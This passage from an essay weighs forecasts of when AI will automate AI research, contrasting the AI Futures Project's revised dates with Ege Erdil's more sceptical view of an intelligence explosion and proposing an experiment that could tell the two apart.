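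Its dates had already changed considerably. At the end of 2025 its model predicted superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. They deserve credit for publishing their reasons with each revision, but a forecast that moves by years within twelve months should carry wide error bars.

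In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who had long predicted a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants developers to pause.

Ege Erdil remained much more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A company could replace its AI researchers long before machines replaced nurses and builders, so the 2040 date is not directly comparable with 2027. The probabilities are a fairer comparison, since the AI Futures Project gave 35 to 65 percent for nearly the same kind of AI, with a deadline a year earlier.

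Erdil co-wrote Epoch AI's research on algorithmic progress in image recognition, so he knows the data on r well. The disagreement is mainly about whether more and better thinking can make up for a shortage of the other things progress needs. On Patel's podcast in 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who together founded a startup that aims to automate all work, compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were essential to it, but so were many other changes in farming, transport, trade and finance. On this view, AI that does research very quickly still has to wait for larger data centres, experiments and data from real work, so β is low and a loop confined to software soon slows down.

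The AI Futures Project thinks that superhuman AI researchers would find ways around most of these shortages. They could invent methods that learn from less data and get more out of each experiment, and AI would then quickly gain the abilities it still lacked. In that case, office work outside AI research would be automated soon after AI research itself. If Erdil is right, the gap could be more than a decade, and the superhuman AI researcher of 2027 could exist without causing an intelligence explosion.

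The evidence from 2026 fits either view, because AI labour and compute grew together. A company could separate their effects by keeping its research compute flat for six months while running more and better agents. If its models kept improving at the new pace, Erdil's premise would look doubtful. If progress slowed towards the old rate, the AI Futures Project would have to explain what the superhuman AI researchers in its forecasts could do that these agents could not.
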